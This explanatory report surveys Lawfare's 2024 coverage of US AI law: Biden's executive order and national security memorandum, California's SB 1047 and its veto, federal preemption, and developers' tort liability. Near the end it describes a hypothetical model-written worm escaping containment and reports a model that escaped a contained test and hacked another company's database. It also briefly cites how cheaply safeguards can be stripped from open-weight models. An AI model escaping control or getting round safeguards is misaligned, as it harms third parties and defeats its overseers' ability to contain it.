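# Lawfare's AI coverage in 2024: SB 1047, liability, open weights, election deepfakes and the National Security Memorandum

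## Lawfare, the federal executive order and the National Security Memorandum

Lawfare is an American online publication about law and national security. The Lawfare Institute publishes it in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Many of its contributors are law professors, former government lawyers and policy researchers, and its older subjects include surveillance, war powers, cybersecurity and presidential power. By 2024 it also regularly covered advanced AI, because American disputes over the technology had become legal disputes about what a president may order without Congress, what a state may demand of companies, who is liable when a model causes harm, and how far the constitutional protection of speech limits regulation.

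Lawfare covered these disputes in articles, interviews on the Lawfare Daily podcast, and a series on liability for AI harms that it ran with Georgetown University's Institute for Technology Law and Policy. Contributors wrote and spoke in their own names and often disagreed with each other.

Some names recur. Alan Rozenshtein was an associate professor at the University of Minnesota Law School and a senior editor at Lawfare. Kevin Frazier, who hosted podcast episodes on AI, held a Tarbell fellowship at Lawfare and a research post in constitutional studies at the University of Texas at Austin. He has since become a senior editor at Lawfare and the AI Innovation and Law Fellow at the university's law school. Dean Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University.

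The AI models at issue consist largely of weights, billions of numbers that determine how a model responds to an input. Developers set the weights through training, in which the model processes huge amounts of data and software adjusts the weights step by step to reduce error. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It takes far less computation than the original training and can add a skill or remove a safeguard. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune it and nobody can recall it.

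A law aimed at frontier models has to identify them before anyone knows what they can do. The usual method in 2024 was a compute threshold, which applies legal requirements to models trained with more than a set number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Developers can estimate how many calculations a model will need before training it, and more computation has tended to produce more capable models. The link is loose, though, and any fixed threshold becomes outdated as better methods produce the same capability with fewer calculations.

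### Executive Order 14110

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It must rest on the Constitution or on powers Congress has granted, and the next president can revoke it. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives companies one set of duties and agencies a much longer list of tasks.

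Biden based the companies' duties on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. He directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make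 a model misbehave.

A model's capabilities are hard to predict, so the order set interim thresholds based on computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster that size, running at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

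The reporting section imposed only a duty to inform. It gave no official the power to hold back a release, however bad the test results.

The order also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for safe development and red-teaming within 270 days. The Department of Energy had to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Commerce had to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers training large models. It also had to consult the public on open-weight models, and that consultation led to the NTIA report.

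Commerce assigned much of the testing work to a new body inside NIST, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). Britain set up a similar institute at about the same time, and by November 2024 several governments had linked their AI safety institutes in an international network. The AISI could publish guidance and test models that developers agreed to share, but it had no power to demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. It reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, but as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, those agreements did not provide for public transparency or include other frontier companies.

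### From the order to the memorandum

Military and intelligence uses of AI needed separate rules because the guidance that the White House budget office issued in March 2024 did not cover national security systems. Section 4.8 of the order gave two senior White House officials 270 days to draft a national security memorandum for these uses. Biden signed the memorandum, NSM-25, on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. The White House's official text is titled *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

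The NSM had three aims: to keep the United States ahead in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI in national security with suitable safeguards, and to build an international framework for governing the technology. Biden gave the agencies dozens of tasks, most with deadlines. The Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security were to use every available legal authority to bring in foreign AI specialists. Intelligence officials were to list the points in the AI supply chain that a foreign government could most plausibly disrupt. The committee that reviews foreign investment was to consider whether a deal would expose training methods or weights. The White House chief of staff was to coordinate faster permits for data centres and power lines. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International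 Studies, notes that "coordinate" was about as strong a word as the president could use, since Congress, states and local governments hold much of the authority over budgets and permits.

*Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration’s AI National Security Memo* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2024), a podcast Lawfare published four days after the memorandum's release, concentrated on procurement. Aram Gavoor, an associate dean at George Washington University's law school, argued that Washington had funded or built earlier military technologies such as nuclear physics, rocketry and stealth, and had shaped its buying rules around that. Because private companies built frontier models first, he said, the government had to learn to buy something that already existed and would soon be out of date. He borrowed an example from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, of a guided missile whose hardware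 stays the same for years while its software changes perhaps monthly. Gavoor called streamlined procurement the "sleeper" of the whole package, but said that faster buying also makes it easier for a couple of vendors to lock themselves in.

The NSM recognized that danger. It told a working group to recommend rules that would speed up purchases, but also let companies without experienced contracting teams compete and reward systems able to work together. Gavoor's worry remained because these were only goals for the group, whose recommendations were due after 210 days.

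### What the AISI gained

The NSM made the AISI the government's primary point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing of frontier models. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, it was to test at least two such models before release. The tests would cover help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, malicious behaviour without human direction, and the ability to automate the building of other models that could do these things. The AISI also had to write guidance for developers, recommend benchmarks and report to the president every year.

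The memorandum also limited the role of the AI Safety Institute (AISI). It assigned nuclear risk to the Department of Energy and classified testing of cyber capabilities to the National Security Agency. Agencies that wanted to use a model for national security had to evaluate it themselves. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024), Lawfare's second article on the memorandum, is a useful section-by-section guide to this division of labour, but it simplifies one part by assigning chemical and biological threats to the Department of Homeland Security. In the White House text, the AISI leads the unclassified tests for these threats, while Energy, Homeland Security and the AISI jointly plan the classified ones.

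On a related point, Frazier wrongly described the AISI as the "singular" point of contact. The memorandum designates it the "primary" one and expressly leaves agencies free to run their own evaluations. Frazier also wondered whether agencies with their own ties to Anthropic or OpenAI would accept a newcomer as an intermediary, and his doubt about coordination was fair. Colin Shea-Blymyer, writing for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found the respective roles of the AISI and the expert agencies unclear. He counted eight deliverables due within a year from an institute short of money and staff.

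Gavoor's deeper objection was that no statute established the AISI. He asked whether it was a regulatory agency without express authority from Congress, at a time when the Supreme Court had been cutting back agency power. This looks weak as a prediction about litigation, because the recent cases he listed mostly concern agencies that bind or penalise someone, and the AISI could do neither. But he was right that the lack of a statute made the institute less durable. A senior official told CSIS that the NSM served as the institute's "formal charter", but the next president could revoke it. Gavoor said the institute might survive or might be gone on "day one".

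The voluntary design also drew criticism from the other direction. In its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed the AISI's larger role and called for compulsory requirements.

### Prohibited and high-impact uses

Most of the rules for the government's own conduct were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which officials could amend more easily than the NSM. The framework sorted uses of AI by risk.

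Nine uses were off limits. Agencies could not use AI to:

- profile or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights
- unlawfully burden free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people by race, sex, religion and similar traits
- infer someone's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason
- infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics solely from biometric data
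- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a sufficient warning
- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons

The list prohibits less than it appears to. Two of the bans cover conduct that is already unlawful, and five carry a condition or the word "solely". The remaining two, concerning immigration decisions and nuclear weapons, are unconditional, though the immigration ban covers only the final determination.

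Agencies could pursue high-impact uses, the tier below the bans, if they applied safeguards. These uses included real-time biometric tracking for military or police action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, work on immigration classifications short of the final decision, and running malicious software that rewrites itself or spreads without human oversight. Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Defense Department directive. Before a high-impact use, an agency had to write down the expected benefits and the risks, check the quality of the data, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and arrange human oversight. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

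CSIS explains that an agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards if, for instance, they would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer could not delegate that power, had to review every waiver annually, and had to report each one to the department head and the national security adviser within three days.

Parrish and colleagues describe the waiver programme as a way of justifying high-risk uses. This understates it, because a waiver excuses an agency from the precautions. Their article quotes the American Civil Liberties Union's complaint that agencies were "left to police themselves" next to praise for the AISI from ITI, a technology trade association, without further comment. One of Parrish's two co-authors, Omid Ghaffari-Tabrizi, is Google's head of federal civilian policy, according to his Lawfare biography, and Google develops frontier models.

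Sharper criticism appeared at Just Security, another national security law site, which collected experts' reactions. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, both criticised the word "solely", since an agency that wants to watch a protester can nearly always name a second reason. Toomey added that the policy offered no notice or redress to people harmed by a system. Patel acknowledged that agencies had to publish the total number of waivers, but expected little detail because similar requirements had produced sanitised reports before. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, gave the administration considerable credit, but noted that all the required reports went to the president or his adviser and none to Congress.

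The documents support the critics. Both the NSM and the framework state that they create no enforceable rights, which rules out suing under them. Gavoor and Frazier discussed this side of the package only briefly. Gavoor called several of the bans "tautological", and he was interested in the civil rights provisions mainly because he thought they were the part most likely to divide the parties.

### After January 2025

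The Republican platform promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, and Gavoor advised listeners to watch a new president's first two weeks. He expected most of the NSM to survive because both parties wanted it, but he thought the civil rights material was most at risk.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The NSM stayed formally in force much longer, but most of its deadlines fell after Biden left office. He had signed it 88 days before the inauguration, and only two dated tasks in the public text were due in that time: setting up the procurement working group and a coordination group of chief AI officers. The two model tests, the guidance, the agencies' risk rules and the procurement recommendations were left to an administration that had campaigned against the order that led to them.

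Trump replaced the NSM on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", a phrase most naturally read to include the framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) complained of "ideological mandates". Gavoor's analysis holds up fairly well against the new memorandum, which keeps faster procurement, adds an instruction to bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors, and drops the public list of prohibited uses.

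Trump's memorandum also handles reluctant suppliers differently. Gavoor had inferred that Biden's drafters included restraints partly to reassure technology workers who disliked military projects. Trump's memorandum relies on contracts. Companies may not have the ability to disable or degrade a system the armed forces depend on, and agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy.

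NSPM-11 still commits agencies to the Constitution, privacy law and civil liberties. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little instruction on how to honour that commitment. The objection holds for the public text. Any further detail would be in the new governance policy, which Trump gave officials 90 days to write, or in the promised classified annex.

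Testing of private models followed a separate track. The Commerce Department renamed the AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but the order disclaims any mandatory scheme. It uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to determine which models are covered, whereas Biden's order used a published compute threshold.

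The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety to AI security, and warns of gaps if a major developer declines to join the voluntary framework or if 30 days proves too short. Biden's order, by contrast, required companies to report. The government has still used compulsion alongside the voluntary framework. The same analysts mention that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

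Outsiders cannot judge how well the framework works. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date. The tests cover models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

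The AISI's successor is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October 2026 Scale AI published a benchmark of chemistry risks through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An Associated Press investigation, carried in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) on 8 November, found that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The same story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

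## SB 1047 and the dispute over state regulation of AI models

Biden's executive order made developers report on their frontier models but did not tell them which precautions to take. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wanted California to go further and introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and two other advocacy groups. The bill would have applied to any developer that did business in California and trained a large enough model, even if the training took place elsewhere.

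Legislators amended the bill several times before the end of August, and some critics kept attacking provisions it no longer contained. Most arguments about SB 1047 make sense only if the reader knows which version of the bill they address.

### The spring draft

The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in Biden's executive order. It also covered models trained with less compute if they could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

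A developer could avoid most of the duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption" before training began. It had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or would come close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to make certain disasters significantly easier to cause: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or from crimes a model committed autonomously, or something comparably severe. A developer could claim the exemption for a model that would be weaker than an existing one that plainly lacked such capabilities. A developer claiming the exemption had to certify its reasoning, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

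Developers without an exemption would have to protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down, follow official guidance and industry practice, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not lead to these harms. Developers would submit annual certifications to the Division, again under penalty of perjury, and the state attorney general could sue.

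In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed removing the exemption, so that every covered model would need a protocol and a risk assessment. By then the bill applied only to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million.

### The final text and Anthropic's letter

The version the California Legislature passed at the end of August replaced "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law. Before training a covered model, a developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol and publish it with limited redactions. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve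 regulations written by the existing Government Operations Agency, which could change the compute thresholds from 2027.

The attorney general could seek civil penalties when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, on top of any damages.

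Many of these changes followed a letter of 23 July from Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic refused to support the bill as it stood. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state should let companies write their own safety plans and hold them responsible if a catastrophe showed that a plan was inadequate. Wiener's amendments of 15 August met only some of its requests.

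| Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, though the Government Operations Agency took over its main tasks |
| Sharply limit enforcement before any harm | Partly adopted: penalties need harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general can seek court orders earlier |
| Count the quality of a safety plan when judging reasonable care | Adopted |
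| Publish safety plans, with redactions | Adopted |
| Remove the references to perjury | Adopted |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted: $10 million, plus a compute threshold |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | Rejected: the deadline stayed at 72 hours |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Rejected |

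The letter was only one cause of the changes. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* credits talks with industry, academics and open-weight developers. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, so he had a reason to present the changes as the result of broad consultation, but Wiener had been negotiating with several groups for months.

On 21 August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It still worried that audits and early court orders could bring back the rigid enforcement it had objected to.

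### Who is responsible for a fine-tuned model?

Under the final text of SB 1047, a company that downloads a covered open-weight model and fine-tunes it becomes the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning costs more than $10 million and uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A company that spends $12 million on fine-tuning would meet the cost threshold, but would also have to meet the computing threshold.

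The company's $12 million passes the cost test. The bill sets $100 million next to 10^26 operations, which gives a rough price for compute. At that price, $12 million buys 1.2 × 10^25 operations, well short of the 3 × 10^25 threshold, so the original developer remains responsible under the bill. Responsibility would pass to the company if the price of 10^26 operations fell to $40 million or less, because $12 million would then buy at least 3 × 10^25.

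The original developer would have a duty to take reasonable care over foreseeable modifications. It would be responsible for harm done by the company's version only if it had breached that duty and its own model had caused or materially enabled the harm. The company would have no developer's duties under the bill, but people it injured could still sue it under ordinary law.

*Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) mentions only the $10 million test, which would give the wrong answer in this case. *Guide to SB 1047* (thezvi) states both tests and adds that the original developer stays responsible for cheaper fine-tunes. That was surely the intention, but the definition of a "covered model derivative" oddly lists fine-tuned copies only where the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it leaves out cheaper fine-tunes, which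 are more common.

The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to shift after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety whatever changes others made to it below the threshold.

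### Weil's support and Ball and Rozenshtein's opposition

Lawfare published its first long assessment of the bill on 8 May, when the April draft was current. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the bill an important first step and its precautions reasonable (Weil, 2024). He accepted that it might hold back open-weight releases, but thought developers should restrict access to a model if they could not be confident that it was incapable of enormous damage.

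Weil objected mainly to the exemption. By his summary, a developer that reasonably and in good faith, but wrongly, decided that its model was harmless would not have broken the law. He preferred strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm however careful they had been. The exemption was narrower than his summary suggests. The April text protected a mistaken developer only if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. Removing the exemption in June did not resolve his deeper objection, because the final bill still depended on proving a lack of care.

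Weil also questioned tying penalties to training costs, which are easy to calculate but may be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. He wanted penalties based on risk, clearer rules on punitive damages, and compulsory insurance that increased with a model's hazardous capabilities. The legislature still based penalties on cost, but narrowed the measure from non-labour development costs to the cost of computing power alone.

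Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, argued on 17 June that California should not be making this decision at all. They wanted preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, and gave three reasons:

- **Capacity.** California had a large budget deficit and government pay scales, and its legislators had no access to classified intelligence. They doubted it could oversee such complex technology.
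- **Patchwork.** Companies distribute frontier models nationally over the internet, so differing state rules would obstruct them, and an early mistake could put the whole country on the wrong path.
- **Representation.** Most leading developers are in California, so its legislature would be choosing a trade-off between risk and progress for Americans who could not vote in its elections. They considered this the most fundamental problem.

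The article accepts some state regulation of AI. It separates rules on models, such as licences and mandatory safety tests, from rules on particular uses, such as hiring or policing, and from general laws on conduct that apply regardless of the technology used. It argues that Congress should preempt mainly the rules on models. Ball and Rozenshtein admitted that the lines between these categories are blurry, and they classed many liability rules as rules on models.

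They offered three designs for a federal statute. Congress could forbid state laws that hinder the distribution of open-weight models. It could reserve technical standards to federal bodies such as NIST, while letting states set conditions for their own purchases. Or it could limit state liability rules to a presumption, which a claimant could rebut with evidence, that users are responsible for what they do with a model.

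The distribution design could have become the broadest, although it looks the narrowest. Ball and Rozenshtein suggested extending it so that any provision that would impede open-weight models could not apply to closed models either. They also argued that licensing, mandatory standards and developer liability all burden open-weight models, so the extension would have left little model regulation in place.

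### Rubenstein, Wiener and the absent Congress

Ball, Frazier and colleagues (2024) debated the proposal on the 5 July podcast, *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism*. Rozenshtein said he was arguing about policy. He did not think the bill was unconstitutional, and he expected a challenge based on its effects on interstate commerce to fail under current Supreme Court precedent.

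David Rubenstein, who teaches constitutional law at Washburn University, replied that preemption is a political choice that members of Congress make as representatives of their states. He cited data privacy as a precedent. Industry resisted a national law for years, so California and then other states passed their own. When a federal bill later won bipartisan support, those states would not accept weaker protection, and preemption became one of the issues that defeated it.

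Rubenstein expected the same with AI, a future he called "federalism by default". He could imagine Congress preempting state safety laws in a bargain that replaced them with federal rules, but not preempting them without a replacement. He also thought separate state laws might satisfy more voters than one national compromise.

He remarked that California had started a worldwide debate. Rozenshtein answered that a state bill that draws in the whole country and Europe probably has most of its effects outside the state. He found it harder to reconcile this argument with California's car emission rules, which also shape a national industry. He distinguished them on the ground that Californians breathe the smog, whereas a bioweapon threatens everyone. Rubenstein thought California had enough of an interest because the companies are there and the damage could occur there.

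A month later, in Frazier, Wiener and Patja (2024), *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*, Wiener agreed that AI safety should be a federal matter. But he said that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since the 1990s, and that it had failed on data privacy and net neutrality. He added that Congress could still preempt California's law if it later passed its own AI safety law. Ball and Rozenshtein had already tried to answer this argument. They suggested that Congress had considered catastrophic risk and deliberately given it low priority, and that waiting would let a bad state law shape investment for years.

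Wiener also denied that the bill created new legal risk. He said developers could already be sued, and that their existing liability was "profoundly broader" than anything in the bill. He was right about the scope, since ordinary tort law is not confined to critical harms or $100 million models. But the bill would have left that liability in place and added audits, reporting duties and suits by the attorney general.

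### Would the bill have banned open-weight models?

On the 4 October podcast, Rozenshtein said that, as he read it, the law "basically banned open source", and invited the others to correct him. He was referring to the requirement to build in a shutdown capability, or kill switch, which would not work on downloaded copies.

Ball corrected him, pointing out that the drafters had removed that duty for open-weight models. The final text requires a shutdown capability only for models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Frazier objected that anyone who fine-tuned a model for more than $10 million would need a kill switch, but they too would need one only for models and derivatives they controlled.

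Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) traces the mistake to the wording of a June amendment, which limited the duty to derivatives under the developer's control but still referred to "a covered model" without qualification. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the provision would destroy open-weight development. Brookings considers it ambiguous whether her claim was correct for that version, and the August amendments removed the ambiguity.

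The duty of reasonable care still posed a more serious difficulty. Brookings reports that a determined person can strip the safeguards from current open-weight frontier models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that releasing the weights of a really dangerous model was unreasonable, whatever safeguards it shipped with. Ball could not see how open releases could comply once models became as capable as he expected them to be within three or four years.

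The claim that the bill amounted to a ban is wrong for the models of 2024, which nobody had shown to be capable of critical harm. It is plausible for a later model that could materially help an attacker once its safeguards were removed. Supporters such as Weil would have said that preventing the release of such a model was the purpose of the bill. Brookings adds that existing tort law might already discourage such a release, but it understates what was new in the bill when it says that the attorney general could sue only once harm had happened or was imminent. That condition applied to penalties, but the bill lists court orders separately and without it, as Anthropic had noticed.

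### The veto

The final bill passed the Senate by 29 votes to 9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. By then, national politicians had joined the debate, which is unusual for a state bill. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it.

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His message begins with the AI industry's importance to California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He wrote that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wrote that a California-only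 approach "may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence, and did not side with those who wanted to leave the matter to Washington.

Rozenshtein found Newsom's veto message extremely puzzling. Newsom seemed worried about innovation, yet his criticism of the size threshold implied regulating more models, which would burden innovation further. Ball agreed that the message was full of contradictions.

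Much of the contradiction disappears if Newsom wanted rules based on the risk of each use, because a size threshold covers harmless uses of large models and misses dangerous small ones. Ball saw this possibility and disliked it because it could lead to separate AI rules for dentists, plumbers and everyone else. Rozenshtein thought regulation by sector was the only realistic future, and gave the example of lawyers who must check that a model has not invented the cases they cite. The two had jointly defended state regulation of uses in June, but they disagreed about how much of it there should be. Even on this reading, Newsom's remark about basic functions does not describe the bill well, since the bill's duties concerned critical harm and fell on model developers.

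Ball defended Newsom's doubts about compute thresholds by pointing to OpenAI's o1 models, released in mid-September. These models write thousands of words of hidden reasoning before answering, so they gain ability from computation during use, while a compute threshold counts only training. Ball believed that SB 1047 would not have covered o1, although it led the benchmarks at the time, and that the smaller o1-mini was probably far below the threshold.

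The April draft partly addressed this problem with a clause on models with equivalent performance, which Weil had praised. The clause could have covered a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Later drafts dropped it and added the $100 million minimum to reassure smaller companies. Starting in 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but it could not have changed the $100 million minimum.

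### SB 53, the RAISE Act and preemption

Ball thought parts of the bill were worth keeping, including published safety plans, whistleblower protections and possibly audits. He wanted the public to learn more about frontier developers, preferably through a federal law, before anyone regulated them in detail. Frazier challenged those who had opposed the bill on federalism grounds to get Congress to act.

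After the veto, California acted first. Newsom convened a group of experts, led by Li and two others, to study frontier models, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener then wrote SB 53, a narrower bill that made companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding. Newsom signed it in September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares the laws that followed SB 1047. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents, the deadline Anthropic sought unsuccessfully in 2024. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It also requires published frameworks, but it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, as SB 1047 did. Fines reach $1 million for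 a first violation. A 2026 Illinois law brings back audits, which large frontier developers must undergo annually from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. Most of the ideas that survived from SB 1047 are ones that Ball, who opposed that bill, had wanted to keep. There is now a mild version of the patchwork that he and Rozenshtein feared, in which the state laws closely resemble each other and differ mainly in deadlines, audits and penalties.

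Preemption has gone much as Rubenstein predicted. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three major bills to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

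## Tort liability for AI developers

Wiener was right that people could sue AI developers without SB 1047. Tort law lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Judges make most tort law, state by state and case by case, and it applies to new technologies without new legislation.

Lawfare published an exchange on AI developers' tort liability in the spring and summer of 2024, then a series of primers on liability called *AI on Trial*. Rozenshtein edited the series with Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham. Georgetown Law's *AI on Trial* (2024), which announced a conference that September, lists the primers' subjects as negligence, products liability, regulatory enforcement, intellectual property and the First Amendment.

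### What a claimant must prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) divides a negligence claim into elements. The claimant must show that each element is more likely true than not.

The developer must first have owed the injured person a duty of care. Courts now define this duty broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others, so defendants seldom contest it. An exception that matters for AI is that people generally have no duty to stop a third party from doing harm, unless they had custody of that person or actively increased the danger.

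Breach means taking less care than a reasonably prudent person in the same position would. A hobbyist who trains models has to know what a prudent modeller would know. Following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry is too lax, but the law does not expect anyone to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice.

Causation has two parts. Factual cause means that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, so a developer may argue that the missing safeguard would not have prevented it. Proximate cause excludes injuries that are too remote or unforeseeable. Choi thinks developers will gain little by arguing that the model acted unpredictably, because they chose to release a volatile system without proper controls.

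Finally, the plaintiff must have suffered an actual injury, normally bodily harm or property damage. Courts often reject claims for purely economic loss, such as lost profits, and for emotional distress alone. A developer that takes a grave risk but causes no injury is not liable. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts that anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster.

Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove breach. One form covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add activities to this category.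 They also tend not to impose this form of liability on manufacturers for dangerous objects that have left their control.

Products liability is a separate body of law for defective products. In most states much of it now depends on reasonableness, though lawyers often call it strict. It applies to a model only if the model is a "product". In 2024 the most common view was that software was not a product unless it was built into a physical object. Choi also questioned whether AI services are products, because teams of people keep managing them after release.

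### Three accidents

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three imaginary cases in which they think a developer could plausibly be liable under existing law.

In the first, researchers testing a powerful model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The negligence claim is strong. No outsider intervened, and the dispute would be about breach, meaning whether a prudent laboratory would have contained the test better. Strict liability fits better here than in the other two cases because the company was handling the danger itself, like a firm that stores explosives. Products liability would not help, since the company had sold nothing. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) mentions a similar incident that has since occurred, in which an OpenAI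 model escaped from a contained test and hacked another company's online database.

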